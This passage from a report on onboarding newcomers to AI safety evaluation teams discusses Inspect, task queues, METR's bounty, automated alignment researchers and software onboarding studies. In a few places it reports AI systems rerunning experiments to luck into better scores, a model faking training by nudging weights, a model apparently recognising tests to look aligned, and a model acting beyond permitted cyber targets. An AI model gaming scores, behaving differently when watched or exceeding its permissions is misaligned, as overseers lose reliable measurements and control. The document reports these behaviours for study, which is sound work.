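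The paper nevertheless concluded that the cohorts had increased contributions while maintaining quality. A few months later, in September 2025, the project's users were less positive. Arcadia Impact, which then ran the collection, had detailed feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI. Some did not trust the evaluations and repeated the quality checks themselves, which sharing should have made unnecessary. Evaluations crashed, or tools failed unnoticed. An update to other software broke some evaluations, and users who wanted to change a scorer or sandbox often had to edit the source code. Arcadia Impact reported these complaints in a funding bid, so it had some reason to stress them, but they also reflect badly on its own work.

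The maintainers' main answer was that they had too few people. Arcadia Impact had asked for funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. That was about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and proposed changes promptly. Donors on the funding site Manifund covered the $50,000 it requested for the next three months.

Despite more funding, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Contributors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers said that a single package could not stay stable when its evaluations needed conflicting versions of other software, and that thorough checks on every submission created too much friction. Each evaluation now installs separately, so a change to one can't break another. Submitted code only has to use Inspect, mark its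 tasks in the standard way, include a standard packaging file and fix the versions of any outside data. The maintainers run further quality checks, but mostly publish the results for users instead of blocking weak submissions.

The maintainers became stricter about changes to their existing code. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), from November, they accept pull requests only from contributors they have approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents, but a person has to review and test the code before submitting it. A language model then does the first review, which saves the maintainers some time.

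This makes it easier for a newcomer under time pressure to find new evaluations, but harder to know which ones to trust. An expert should probably choose the evaluations, and the newcomer can then read a sample of the logs before anyone relies on the scores.

### The case against a shared tool

Before deciding to adopt Inspect, Apollo Research listed the drawbacks of switching. It thought that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs, and that it would lose control over the design. Its own framework enforced strict data types, which catch some programming errors early, and Inspect did not. Outside maintainers might take longer to add the features Apollo wanted, and a general tool would be more complicated than one built for Apollo's own work.

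The trial eased some of these worries. Apollo's staff often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and the Inspect team had added many of the features they asked for by the next morning. But Inspect was much newer then and had fewer users to satisfy. Outsiders can also add features. One grant recipient reported on Manifund having 56 changes accepted across the Inspect projects in seven months, 28 of them in Inspect itself.

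Apollo expected the institute to maintain the software for at least a few years. A safety team also has to consider that a government could lose interest or cut the budget. The open licence would let others maintain the code, though somebody would have to pay them. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founders include Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is now another organisation that can take on such work. In May 2026 Anthropic handed it Petri, a tool for testing models for behaviour such as deception, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company. Anthropic described Petri as joining Inspect at Meridian Labs.

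Frequent updates are another drawback. Inspect reached version 0.3.224 on 20 May 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026), and by 23 November Inspect Evals required at least version 0.3.285. If the developers released every number in between, they published a new version about every three days. Users don't have to install each one, and a team under time pressure would do better to stay on one version until the release.

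Some research doesn't fit Inspect easily. A critic of METR's tests objected in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR ran models in Inspect, not in commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which probably get better work out of a model. If so, the tests understate what people can do with these models. The critic wrongly described Inspect as METR's own tool, but the objection still applies to any team that uses a weak agent. Inspect's developers now offer an add-on that runs Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as solvers, and the UK AI Security Institute lists other add-ons for different kinds of sandbox. These help with tests of agents, but Inspect would have been much less useful to a programme like REMIX, where people changed values inside a model as it ran.

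*Every Eval Ever* (2026) instead standardises only the format of results, so teams could keep their own tools and still compare findings. If two teams report different scores for the same model, the shared repository keeps both and records the discrepancy. This requires less of each team, but a newcomer would still have to learn the team's code.

Shared code can also spread mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warned that a central collection could become a single point of failure, and that errors or biases in its evaluations could affect the whole field. For example, CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of cyberattack tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals, so a mistake there could have affected two governments' results. Inspect itself also has bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's recent list of fixes includes one for a bug that cut off long replies from Google's Gemini models at an output limit.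 Anyone who tested Gemini on long tasks before the fix may have underrated it.

In a private tool, such a mistake would affect only one team, but fewer people would be looking for it. An engineer at the institute says users' bug reports have helped guide Inspect's development. However, two teams that share faulty code can both get the same wrong result, so when a result could decide a release, it would be worth having someone repeat the test with separately written code.

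### Adopting Inspect or documenting a private tool

A team with its own framework could write a guide to it instead of switching to Inspect. Suppose each of the six engineers needs two weeks to learn the undocumented framework, one week with a good guide, one week to learn Inspect from scratch, and no time if they already know Inspect. Suppose also that writing the guide takes 2 expert-weeks and moving the old evaluations to Inspect takes 6. The only evidence for any of these figures is Apollo's estimate of "weeks", and the rest are guesses. On the earlier assumptions, cutting all six engineers' ramp-up by a week is worth 3 expert-weeks.

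| | Write a guide | Move to Inspect, engineers new to it | Move to Inspect, engineers know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-weeks spent | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Expert-weeks gained from faster ramp-up | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Net result for one group of six | +1 | −3 | 0 |

The guide is the better choice for a single group of newcomers. Moving to Inspect is better if several groups come and most of the newcomers know Inspect, or if maintaining a private framework takes the team a lot of time each year. Apollo switched mainly for reasons of the second kind, to avoid duplicated effort, share evaluations with partners and get features that would have taken it months to build. It did not mention training newcomers, and nobody seems to have measured whether Inspect shortens ramp-up time.

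A team that has not yet built a framework has nothing to move and can start with Inspect. A team with an old framework can reduce the work of switching by writing only its new evaluations in Inspect and leaving the old ones alone until it needs them again. Newcomers may have to learn both systems for a while, so the team should switch well before a crisis.

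## Lists of separate tasks that newcomers and AI agents can take

Six engineers who have finished a course and learned the team's software still need work to do. If an expert has to think up each task, explain it and answer questions about it, the team loses much of the time that the preparation saved. A task queue can avoid some of this. It is a list of self-contained tasks, each with the information needed to start and a test of completion. Newcomers and coding agents (AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps) can take tasks from the queue without waiting for an expert.

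### What makes a task easy to hand over

A newcomer or AI agent needs to know which files to open, what access to ask for and what the finished work should look like. Experts often leave much of this in private messages. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes giving an AI agent real tasks from open-source software projects. METR's staff worried that the written descriptions might not be enough, so they read every one. They decided that the agent had what it needed, because developers on those projects discuss everything in public and document their code well. A safety team that discusses its evaluations in a chat channel can't assume that its written task descriptions are enough.

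The task should also depend on few other tasks, or one engineer will sit idle until another has finished. It needs an objective test so that newcomers can tell for themselves whether they are done.

The remaining condition is that checking must cost much less than doing. Suppose an expert would need e hours to do a task, w hours to write it up for the queue and c hours to check what comes back, and suppose the chance of a usable result is a. Handing the task over saves expert time if

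a × e > w + c

If a task would take an expert 16 hours, takes 3 hours to write up and 1 hour to check, and has an even chance of success, the team spends 4 hours to save an expected 8. If the only way to check the result is to redo the work, checking takes as long as an expert would take to do the task, and the team always loses time.

### Nanda's 200 problems

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a series of forum posts by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, was an early attempt to give outsiders a list like this. It opened with a guide to getting started, and each later post covered one area, such as very small language models, models trained on simple algorithms, or the search for circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) in real models.

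The guide gave readers a clear place to begin, but most of the problems were open questions with no answer to check against. Someone who thought they had found a circuit still needed an experienced researcher to tell them whether they were right.

There is some evidence that people used the list. One reader put all the problems into a spreadsheet so others could scan them, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Nobody seems to have counted how many problems people attempted or solved.

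In July 2024 Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. For example, it doesn't mention sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal values into simpler parts that a person might be able to interpret. By then he thought sparse autoencoders were one of the more interesting areas.

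Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team Nanda leads spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them a lower priority. The team had mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's internal values from a limited number of parts. The numbers improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvements mattered. It learned far more by testing predictions. One prediction, that a classifier built on these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, mostly turned out to be false.

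If a team had put "reduce the rebuilding error" in its queue in early 2024, the task would have had a clear start, few dependencies and a score that anyone could check in minutes, but it would have kept newcomers busy on something the experts were about to abandon. Google DeepMind now recommends a stricter test for choosing a measure, asking whether you would really believe you had moved closer to your goal if you succeeded at it. Each queue entry should probably also have a date after which nobody starts it without asking.

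Updating a list for a whole field takes a lot of work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of that field's main problems, involved about thirty researchers from 18 organisations. A team that keeps twenty tasks for its own use has far less to maintain, and its experts already know which ones are out of date.

### METR's bounty for test tasks

METR gave outsiders a more tightly defined job: writing tasks for testing AI agents, such as building a web version of an obscure board game. In early 2024, METR's *Bounty* offered $20 (paid as a 10% chance of $200) for an idea that METR went on to develop, and $200 for a good specification. For a working, tested task, it paid three times what it would cost to hire a person to complete it. If an engineer earning $100 an hour would need ten hours, the task's author would get $3,000, or $4,500 with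 a 50% bonus for a particularly useful task.

METR's *Introduction* to its later guide simplified this to $300 per hour a professional would need to complete a task, and reported that METR had paid out over $100,000. At that rate, the money bought tasks that would take one professional about eight weeks in total.

METR's *Specification* page listed what authors had to write down before coding: the purpose of the task, the files and outside resources available, the exact instructions to the agent, the steps and likely sticking points, an estimate of how long the task would take a human, and the scoring rules. METR promised comments within a few days. A bad idea wastes little work at that stage because nobody has built anything yet.

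METR said that its main difficulty was quality assurance. An agent might fail because a file was missing or the instructions were ambiguous, or succeed through a shortcut the author had overlooked. METR's *Quality Assurance* page required a trial run by someone other than the author, who had only the instructions and resources that the agent would get. The tester logged progress about every half hour and noted anything confusing. For very long tasks, the tester could instead read the instructions, look around and describe an approach. This is a good way to find out whether a queue entry makes sense, as long as the tester does not already know the answer.

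Authors had to find their own testers and share the payment with them, which moved much of the checking off METR's staff. It also meant that author and tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours, as a contributor wrote in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor was sure that both had been honest, but METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

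Strangers also asked a lot of questions under the bounty announcement, including about a wrong link, a list of permissions that only METR's staff could open, and an error message caused by opening a file in the wrong program. One person who knew Python but not Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run, asked for a video call. A METR staff member replied that they probably didn't have time.

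METR does not seem to have published its acceptance rate, but other projects that collect test tasks from outsiders give some idea of what it might have been. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports accepting 87 of 400 submissions (22%), and *FrontierPhysics* (2026) 56 of 182 (31%). *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) reports a rejection rate of only about 25%, but its human reviewers see only tasks that have passed automatic checks, so the figure probably leaves out the weakest submissions. If 22% of results are usable, delegating saves an expert time only when each usable result replaces more than four and a half hours of the expert's own work for every hour spent writing and checking a task.

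*FrontierPhysics* recruited more reviewers from among its contributors. People whose own tasks had passed a first check could review others' tasks after a one-to-one meeting and an audit of their first review. A safety team could similarly ask an engineer who has finished two or three tasks from the queue to check the next person's.

METR stopped taking task submissions in November 2024. *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but invites people to write tasks as paid contractors instead. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a METR researcher said that creating good tasks from scratch is very expensive, and that METR had spent over $150,000 just on timing people as they attempted them. METR can reuse a task on every new model, so it may be worth spending three times as much to write a task as it costs to do it once. A safety team that needs a job done once should spend only a small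 fraction of the job's cost on writing its description.

### Good first issues

Open-source projects have been giving small tasks to strangers for much longer. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, maintainers can label a bug or request a "good first issue" to show that it suits a newcomer. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, according to earlier research, newcomers never solve many of these issues, and direct mentoring helps them succeed more than a supply of suitable tasks does.

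*Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) reports that newcomers were more likely to solve an issue when an expert got involved, but less likely to keep contributing. The help may not be the cause, since experts may step in more often for people who are struggling, who may be more likely to leave anyway. The study also linked staying to earlier skill and willingness, but found that first contributions explained little about who stayed.

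For the team of twelve, the result about solving issues matters more. Its engineers are employees on assignment, so they are unlikely to leave after one task as a volunteer might. But if these findings carry over, many tasks will go unfinished if the engineers have no one to ask. Each entry needs a named person who has set aside time for questions. Some companies also give new staff a trivial first task to practise with the tools, which should prevent some of the questions about broken accounts and wrong file types.

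### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI agents can also work on a queue, and Anthropic published a large test of this in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it.

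Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked that the code matched the paper and did not use forbidden data. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and shared the result with the other agents before starting the next round.

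The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each benchmark (a standard test), it is

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. On one hallucination benchmark the baseline was 0.577, so a method that reached 0.70 would close 0.123/0.423, or 29%, of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 10% on three of them, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it fails to improve even one, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't win by mastering a single test.

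The best methods improved the models on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on alignment. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

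For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing a total of 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

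Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, whereas the agents could adjust after failed attempts. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

The check for side effects was also loose. It was meant to reject methods that made a model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but at these sample sizes a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. All ten winning models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

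People and agents are also tempted to cheat when they have a numerical target. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, and before accepting a benchmark they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. This let an agent try hundreds of ideas without anyone having to judge each one. A team with a queue of tasks therefore has reason to spend expert time on defining how to tell when a task is done, and much less on suggesting methods.

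### Work that resists being cut up

All ten failures were ones that researchers already knew how to measure. The most important safety work may not be like this, and a queue may fill up with whatever is easiest to score. METR (2026) notes that every task in its tests of AI agents is self-contained, while most human projects that last months need people to work together. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk from around the end of 2024, METR's Beth Barnes wondered how many real tasks have a clear measure of success and can be restarted with little loss after a failure.

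The cases support much of this objection. A team can't queue a fix for a problem that nobody has noticed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside its permitted targets. A newcomer could have built that exercise from a good description, but somebody first had to know it was needed.

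It is also hard to write a task entry that tells people to doubt good results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model had recognised the tests, and when they suppressed this awareness inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind uses the case to argue for measurable tasks. Suppressing the awareness was such a task, but the useful step was doubting the 0% result.

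Chen and colleagues add that research is hard to hand off when people cannot reliably judge the results, as in scalable oversight, where a wrong answer can look right to the reviewer. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each attempt takes a long time. Choosing a research direction is hard to hand off too, as Nanda's list showed.

Some work that looks impossible to split up can still be tested with a clever setup. Google DeepMind describes a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Understanding a model is usually hard to score, but this exercise could be scored because the researchers already knew the answer.

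The team of twelve doesn't need all its work to be separable. Under the earlier assumptions, six well-prepared engineers do just under a fifth as much work as the experts, so they will have enough to do if a fifth of the team's work is separable.

AI agents change which fifth that should be. If a computer can score a task in minutes and a failed attempt does no harm, an agent will often do it more cheaply than an engineer. Newcomers are more useful on tasks that require reading. Barnes described a model that was supposed to train another model. It skipped the training, slightly altered the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and matched the required performance. The score looked fine, so people had to read the transcript to find out what had happened.

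### A sample entry

The entry below is an invented example for the team of twelve. The new model has failed most of a cyberattack evaluation, and the team needs to know whether the model lacks the skill or failed for some other reason. An expert would need about 16 hours to read the 120 failed runs, at eight minutes each. Writing the entry and labelling 20 runs in advance takes about 5 hours, and checking the result takes 1 more. By the formula above, handing off the task saves expert time on average if the chance of a usable result is above 6/16, or about 38%.

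The 20 labelled runs are the objective test. A newcomer who labels runs correctly 95% of the time has a 92% chance of matching the expert on at least 18, while one who is right 80% of the time has about a 21% chance. The test is imperfect, so the expert also reads a few of the other runs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the new model fail 120 runs of the cyberattack evaluation? |
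| Why it matters | We can treat a low score as reassuring only if the model really tried. If more than 12 runs failed for another reason, we will fix the problem and run the evaluation again before the release decision. |
| Start here | Open the folder "failed runs", which holds 120 Inspect logs. Then read the page "labels", which defines each label and gives two examples. |
| You need | Read access to the folder and a working copy of Inspect. You don't need a GPU or any other task's results. |
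| What to do | Read each run from beginning to end. Label it "refused", "faulty setup", "ran out of turns" or "tried and failed". If two labels fit, use whichever comes first in that list. Copy the line that decided it. |
| Using AI | The team's internal coding agent may suggest labels. Read the run yourself before you accept one. Don't paste logs into outside tools. |
| Hand in | A table with the run number, label and deciding line for all 120 runs, and half a page on any patterns you noticed. |
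| Finished when | Every run has a label and a deciding line, and your labels match Maria's on at least 18 of the 20 runs she has already labelled. She won't tell you which 20. |
| Leave alone | Don't change or rerun the evaluation. If you find a fault, write it down and carry on. |
| Ask for help | Maria wrote the evaluation and answers questions every day from 2.00 to 2.30. Ask her if you have spent 20 minutes on one run, or if five runs fit none of the labels. |
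| Time | Two to three days for you, and one hour for Maria to check. |
| Trial run | Tom, who has never worked on this evaluation, followed these instructions for ten runs on 3 March. He found "faulty setup" unclear, so we rewrote the definition. |
| Expires | 1 April, or as soon as we change the evaluation. After that, ask Maria before you start. |

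## Microsoft and Beko: two measured attempts to speed up onboarding

The closest measurements of how quickly newcomers become useful come from ordinary software work. Microsoft has tried giving new developers a trivial first task, and also an AI tool that helps them set up and find their way around. The appliance maker Beko has turned its experts' explanations of a program into guided tours that newcomers can follow on their own.

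### Microsoft's trivial first task

*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Microsoft uses to measure the productivity of tens of thousands of its developers. One measure is the time from a new hire's arrival to their first pull request. Microsoft aims for seven days, and for the tenth pull request within the next few weeks.

Giving newcomers a very small first task shortens their time to first pull request, since correcting a typo takes less time than fixing a bug. One Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers deliberately assigned new hires a trivial first pull request, and their time improved by 30%. Over their first twelve months, those new hires also made 23% more pull requests than a control group.

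Houck and colleagues explain this from interviews with the participants, who cared less about the code in their first pull request than about setting up their machines, learning the tools and processes, and picking up the team's vocabulary. To correct one misspelt word, a newcomer needs permission to change the code, a machine that can download and build it, some idea of where the file is, and a colleague who will review the change. A newcomer who starts with a fix like this finds out in the first few days if any of these is missing. Someone who starts with a hard bug might read code for two weeks before trying to submit a change and discovering that a permission is missing.

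Microsoft's developers had been complaining about these obstacles for years. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied records from 2009 to 2014 for eight of the company's product groups and surveyed 411 developers who had joined 6 to 13 months earlier. About two-thirds of them said poor documentation delayed a newcomer's first check-in (a change added to the team's main code). Many also blamed the time it took to get access and permissions or to set up their machines. They suggested attaching permissions to a team instead of to each person, so that newcomers would get them all on joining. A safety team could ask its employer for this well before a crunch.

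A small first task may also help people feel that they are making progress. In 2019, Microsoft researchers interviewed 15 managers, along with 32 developers who had just joined a new team. A third of the developers came from elsewhere in the company. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) reports that finishing a task made newcomers more confident. Slow progress made them less confident, even when they knew that nobody expected them to be quick. Most of the managers started people on simple tasks and gradually gave them harder ones.

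Teams under pressure tended instead to give newcomers whatever was most urgent. Twelve developers across all the teams started this way, including four of the six who had joined teams under pressure, and eight of the twelve described their tasks as challenging. One said she had no confidence about an urgent task and wondered why her manager had given it to her. Another enjoyed his, because his colleagues were too busy to care about small mistakes and he felt safe asking for help. The two managers who always assigned work by priority made up for the difficulty by pairing newcomers with experienced developers, which takes expert time. These numbers are small, but a team with twelve weeks to go will be tempted to put its six engineers on the most urgent problem straight away. Spending half a day on a typo first would probably save time.

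### How far to trust the 30% and the 23%

Houck and colleagues describe the experiment in a single paragraph. They don't say how many new hires took part, how long a first pull request usually took, how uncertain the two percentages are, or how Microsoft decided who would get the trivial task. If Microsoft chose at random, the comparison with the control group is fair. If managers volunteered their teams, those managers may already have looked after newcomers well, and their new hires might have had a better year even without the task.

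The 23% increase is also too large for a head start to explain. If developers make pull requests at a steady rate after their first, a 30% faster start would produce 23% more pull requests in a year only if the control group took about 23 weeks to make its first one. Microsoft's target is one week. So either the trivial task changed how people worked for months afterwards, or the two groups differed from the start.

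People who start with a tiny pull request may go on making small ones. In an earlier podcast interview, DX's *SPACE framework, PRs per engineer, AI research*, Houck said it is good for developers to split their work into smaller pull requests, because more code then gets through review with less trouble. He may be right, but if the pull requests are smaller, 23% more of them would mean less than 23% more work.

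The older Microsoft study gives another reason for caution. Rastogi and colleagues checked whether new hires who made their first check-in sooner also took less time after it to reach their colleagues' level of output. Across the eight product groups and three measures of output, the correlations between the two times ran from +0.13 to −0.52, and most were close to zero. New hires who started slowly didn't take longer afterwards, and in a few groups they caught up somewhat faster.

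This doesn't contradict the experiment, because these people happened to start early or late and nobody had given them an easy task as a test. But it makes it harder to believe that an early first change causes a good first year. A more modest benefit is consistent with both studies. If the time from first change to full speed stays about the same, a newcomer who makes the first change four days sooner also reaches full speed about four days sooner. For a team with twelve weeks, that is worth the effort of finding a typo for them to fix.

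### FirstMate

The larger figure in the Microsoft paper is a 65% cut in the time to first pull request, from an AI onboarding tool called FirstMate. Houck and colleagues give it one sentence. They say the tool automated setting up a machine, finding documentation and getting oriented in the code, which used to delay new hires for days or weeks, but left the first task as hard as before.

If a first pull request usually takes ten working days, a 65% cut would bring it down to three and a half. Saving six and a half working days for each of the six engineers in the example would be worth about 3.9 expert-weeks under the earlier formula. That assumes they can do nothing useful while they wait for a working machine, which is too pessimistic, since they could read or do exercises.

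Houck and colleagues don't mention a control group for FirstMate, and newcomers at other companies were getting faster at the same time. Engineering Enablement's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) reports data from DX, which measures developer productivity for other companies. Among developers who use AI daily at 400 companies, the average time from joining to a tenth merged pull request fell from 39 days in late 2025 to 33 days in DX's April 2026 figures. If Microsoft compared new hires before and after it introduced FirstMate, some of the 65% would have happened without the tool. A 15% fall over a few months can't account for all of it, though Microsoft's comparison may have covered a longer period.

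Even so, set-up is the part of ramp-up that a computer can most plausibly take over, because newcomers can tell whether the resulting machine works. It is much harder for them to judge whether an AI tool has correctly explained a codebase they have never seen.

### Why pull requests are a poor measure of research

Houck said in the podcast that pull request counts help find obstacles in a company's tools and review process but are an incredibly poor way to assess an individual. Houck and colleagues report that when Microsoft sent its staff home in early 2020 because of the pandemic, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in two months, while 78% of developers said they felt burned out. They also cite research that developers spend only about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included.

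Counting changes also makes newcomers look ready too soon. Rastogi and colleagues measured how long new hires took to match the typical established employee on the number of check-ins, lines changed and files changed. New hires caught up in that order, and in most product groups they took roughly twice as long to catch up on files as on check-ins. So for months a new hire can submit as many changes as the typical established employee while still knowing only a small part of the code.

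Pull requests measure useful work even less well in AI safety research. The engineer who labels the failed cyberattack runs in the sample task could change the release decision without submitting any code. A researcher who tries five training methods and rightly drops all of them may have nothing to merge, while someone who adds a faulty scorer to the shared code gets credit for a pull request.

Coding agents make the count even less informative, because a newcomer can now produce ten pull requests in an afternoon without understanding any of them. DX admits that its measure leaves out the quality of the changes, the rework they cause and how well new hires understand the system. A reader of the newsletter asked whether companies were just shifting the work to the senior engineers who have to check each change. A safety team would learn more by recording when an expert first accepts a newcomer's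 result without redoing it, and how many hours the expert had spent on the newcomer's work by then.

### Lacy: an expert's walkthrough that newcomers can replay

Beko was trying to reduce those expert hours. It has about 50,000 employees, and its software teams mostly onboard new developers through informal mentoring. Researchers from Bilkent University worked with the company for over a year and held more than twenty meetings with its staff. New hires typically needed guidance for about two months. Senior developers found walking newcomers through the code useful but repetitive. Newcomers asked for less help than they wanted because they didn't like to interrupt busy people and often didn't know whom to ask.

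Beko had encouraged people to use AI coding tools, but its managers thought the tools missed the knowledge that mattered most. One director estimated that only about a fifth of the code handles the critical business logic, and said AI can't identify that part.

*LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the researchers and the company built together. Lacy is an add-on for VS Code, a widely used code editor. It produces code tours, which guide a newcomer through a codebase step by step. Each step highlights the relevant lines and shows an explanation next to them, and the next step may be in a different file. Google and Microsoft already had similar tools, but writing a good tour by hand takes a long time, and a tour that an AI system writes alone lacks whatever the experts have never written down.

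In Lacy, the expert selects the files and passages that matter and says, in writing or aloud, what the tour should explain. A language model, which at Beko was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then drafts the steps and quiz questions. The expert corrects the draft, adds information the model didn't have, and publishes the tour. Lacy then assigns it to the newcomers, who can take notes, answer the quiz and attach a question to any step. The expert answers these questions when convenient, and can see from the quiz scores where people got lost.

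Suppose the team of twelve made a tour of its cyberattack evaluation. In drafting one step, the model might correctly write that a certain line removes 15 of the 200 questions. The expert, who was there when the team made that choice, would add the reason, which the model couldn't learn from the code. The answers to those questions had leaked onto the internet, so newcomers must never put the questions back to make the sample larger.

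Lacy can also record an expert explaining code to a colleague. The expert presses a button, and Lacy captures what they say, which files they open and in what order. A language model then arranges this into a tour. This looks like the easiest feature for a busy team to use, since its experts already explain things to one another and the explanations are usually lost afterwards. The trial at Beko did not test it separately.

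### The trial on Bankhet

Kara and colleagues tested Lacy on Bankhet, a finance program of more than 30,000 lines that Beko has used since 2007 to send its payments to banks. When Bankhet stops working, the accounting staff have to make the transfers by hand. Bankhet had no documentation, and the only two engineers who knew it well had become managers.

Both took part as experts. The learners were five developers who might have to maintain Bankhet, three of them new hires and two from other projects. They averaged 4.6 years of programming experience and knew little or nothing about the program.

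Each learner had two sessions of about an hour, each on a different feature of Bankhet. In one, they followed a tour that one of the experts had prepared with AI help, and could also listen to a podcast that Lacy had made from it. In the other, they generated their own tours with AI, without expert input. The researchers varied the order and which feature went with which kind of tour, so that practice or an easier feature wouldn't favour one kind, although five learners can't be divided evenly. After each session, the learners took a quiz and then explained the feature aloud. The other expert rated the explanations against a list of criteria, without knowing which kind of tour the learner had used.

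| | Expert-edited tour | AI-only tour |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 83% | 57% |
| Expert's rating of the spoken explanation | 79% | 76.8% |
| Time to complete the tour | about 25 minutes | about 35 minutes |

The learners barely noticed the difference in quiz scores. Asked whether tours with expert input were more valuable than AI alone, they gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5. Kara and colleagues suspect that fluent AI explanations make people feel they have understood, and warn that a company relying on satisfaction ratings would undervalue the experts' work. The same problem affects ARENA's figures, because participants estimated their own progress.

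### How far five learners can carry the result

One unusual learner could not have caused all of the 26-point gap in average quiz scores, because it amounts to 130 points across the five learners and one person's scores can differ by at most 100. The gap in the experts' ratings is only 2.2 points, or 11 in total, so one learner having a good day could account for all of it.

Chance is harder to rule out altogether. If each learner were equally likely to do better with either kind of tour, all five would do better with the same kind about once in 16 trials. Researchers usually ask for odds of less than one in 20 before they call a result statistically significant, so five people are too few for a simple count of who did better to reach that threshold. Kara and colleagues don't report a significance test.

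The bigger problem is that the same expert prepared the tours and the quizzes. Lacy drafts its quiz questions from the code that a tour covers, so people who followed the expert's tour had already seen the material on the quiz, while people who made their own tours may have spent the hour on something else. The spoken explanations were a fairer test because a different expert wrote the criteria, and on that test the advantage of following the expert's tour almost disappeared.

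The trial is decent evidence that expert editing directs people to what the expert considers important, but weak evidence that they understand the program better as a result. The quiz is a reasonable measure of learning if it asked about the parts of Bankhet that matter, since choosing what to look at is the expert's job and people who missed those parts did learn less. However, the second expert presumably also cared about the parts that matter, and rated the two sets of explanations nearly the same.

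The trial had other limits. It didn't test the tours against a live walkthrough, although learners rated the two about equally in a survey. The researchers tested people straight after each session, so we don't know how much they remembered a month later. They also didn't ask learners to change the program, which is why a newcomer needs to understand it. The researchers had built Lacy themselves, but they have published their code and survey questions so that others can repeat the trial.

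### Expert hours per newcomer

Beko's figures for expert time are rare and useful, even though they come from people's memories. In the company-wide interviews, senior developers estimated that they spent 10–20 hours on each new hire. The two Bankhet experts each said 20–40 hours. The earlier assumptions of 40 hours for an unprepared team and 10 for a prepared one match the ends of Beko's range, but Beko's newcomers got little beyond informal help. An unprepared team might well spend less than 40 hours on each newcomer and still find them slow to start.

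Of the five learners, one recalled that becoming productive at work had previously taken two to four weeks, two recalled one to two months, and two recalled five months or more. The unprepared team's eight weeks is about the same as Beko's typical two months. Some Microsoft managers expected ramp-up to take much longer. One told Ju and colleagues that he allowed six months before a newcomer could work independently. By that standard, none of the six engineers would be ready before the release, so they would have to do useful work while knowing only a small part of the team's code.

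An expert at Beko needed about 30 minutes to make a code tour, compared with 20 minutes for a typical live walkthrough. The tour therefore takes more expert time for one newcomer but less for two or more, if each would otherwise have had a separate walkthrough. But a team in a crunch may get all six newcomers at once, and they can watch the same walkthrough.

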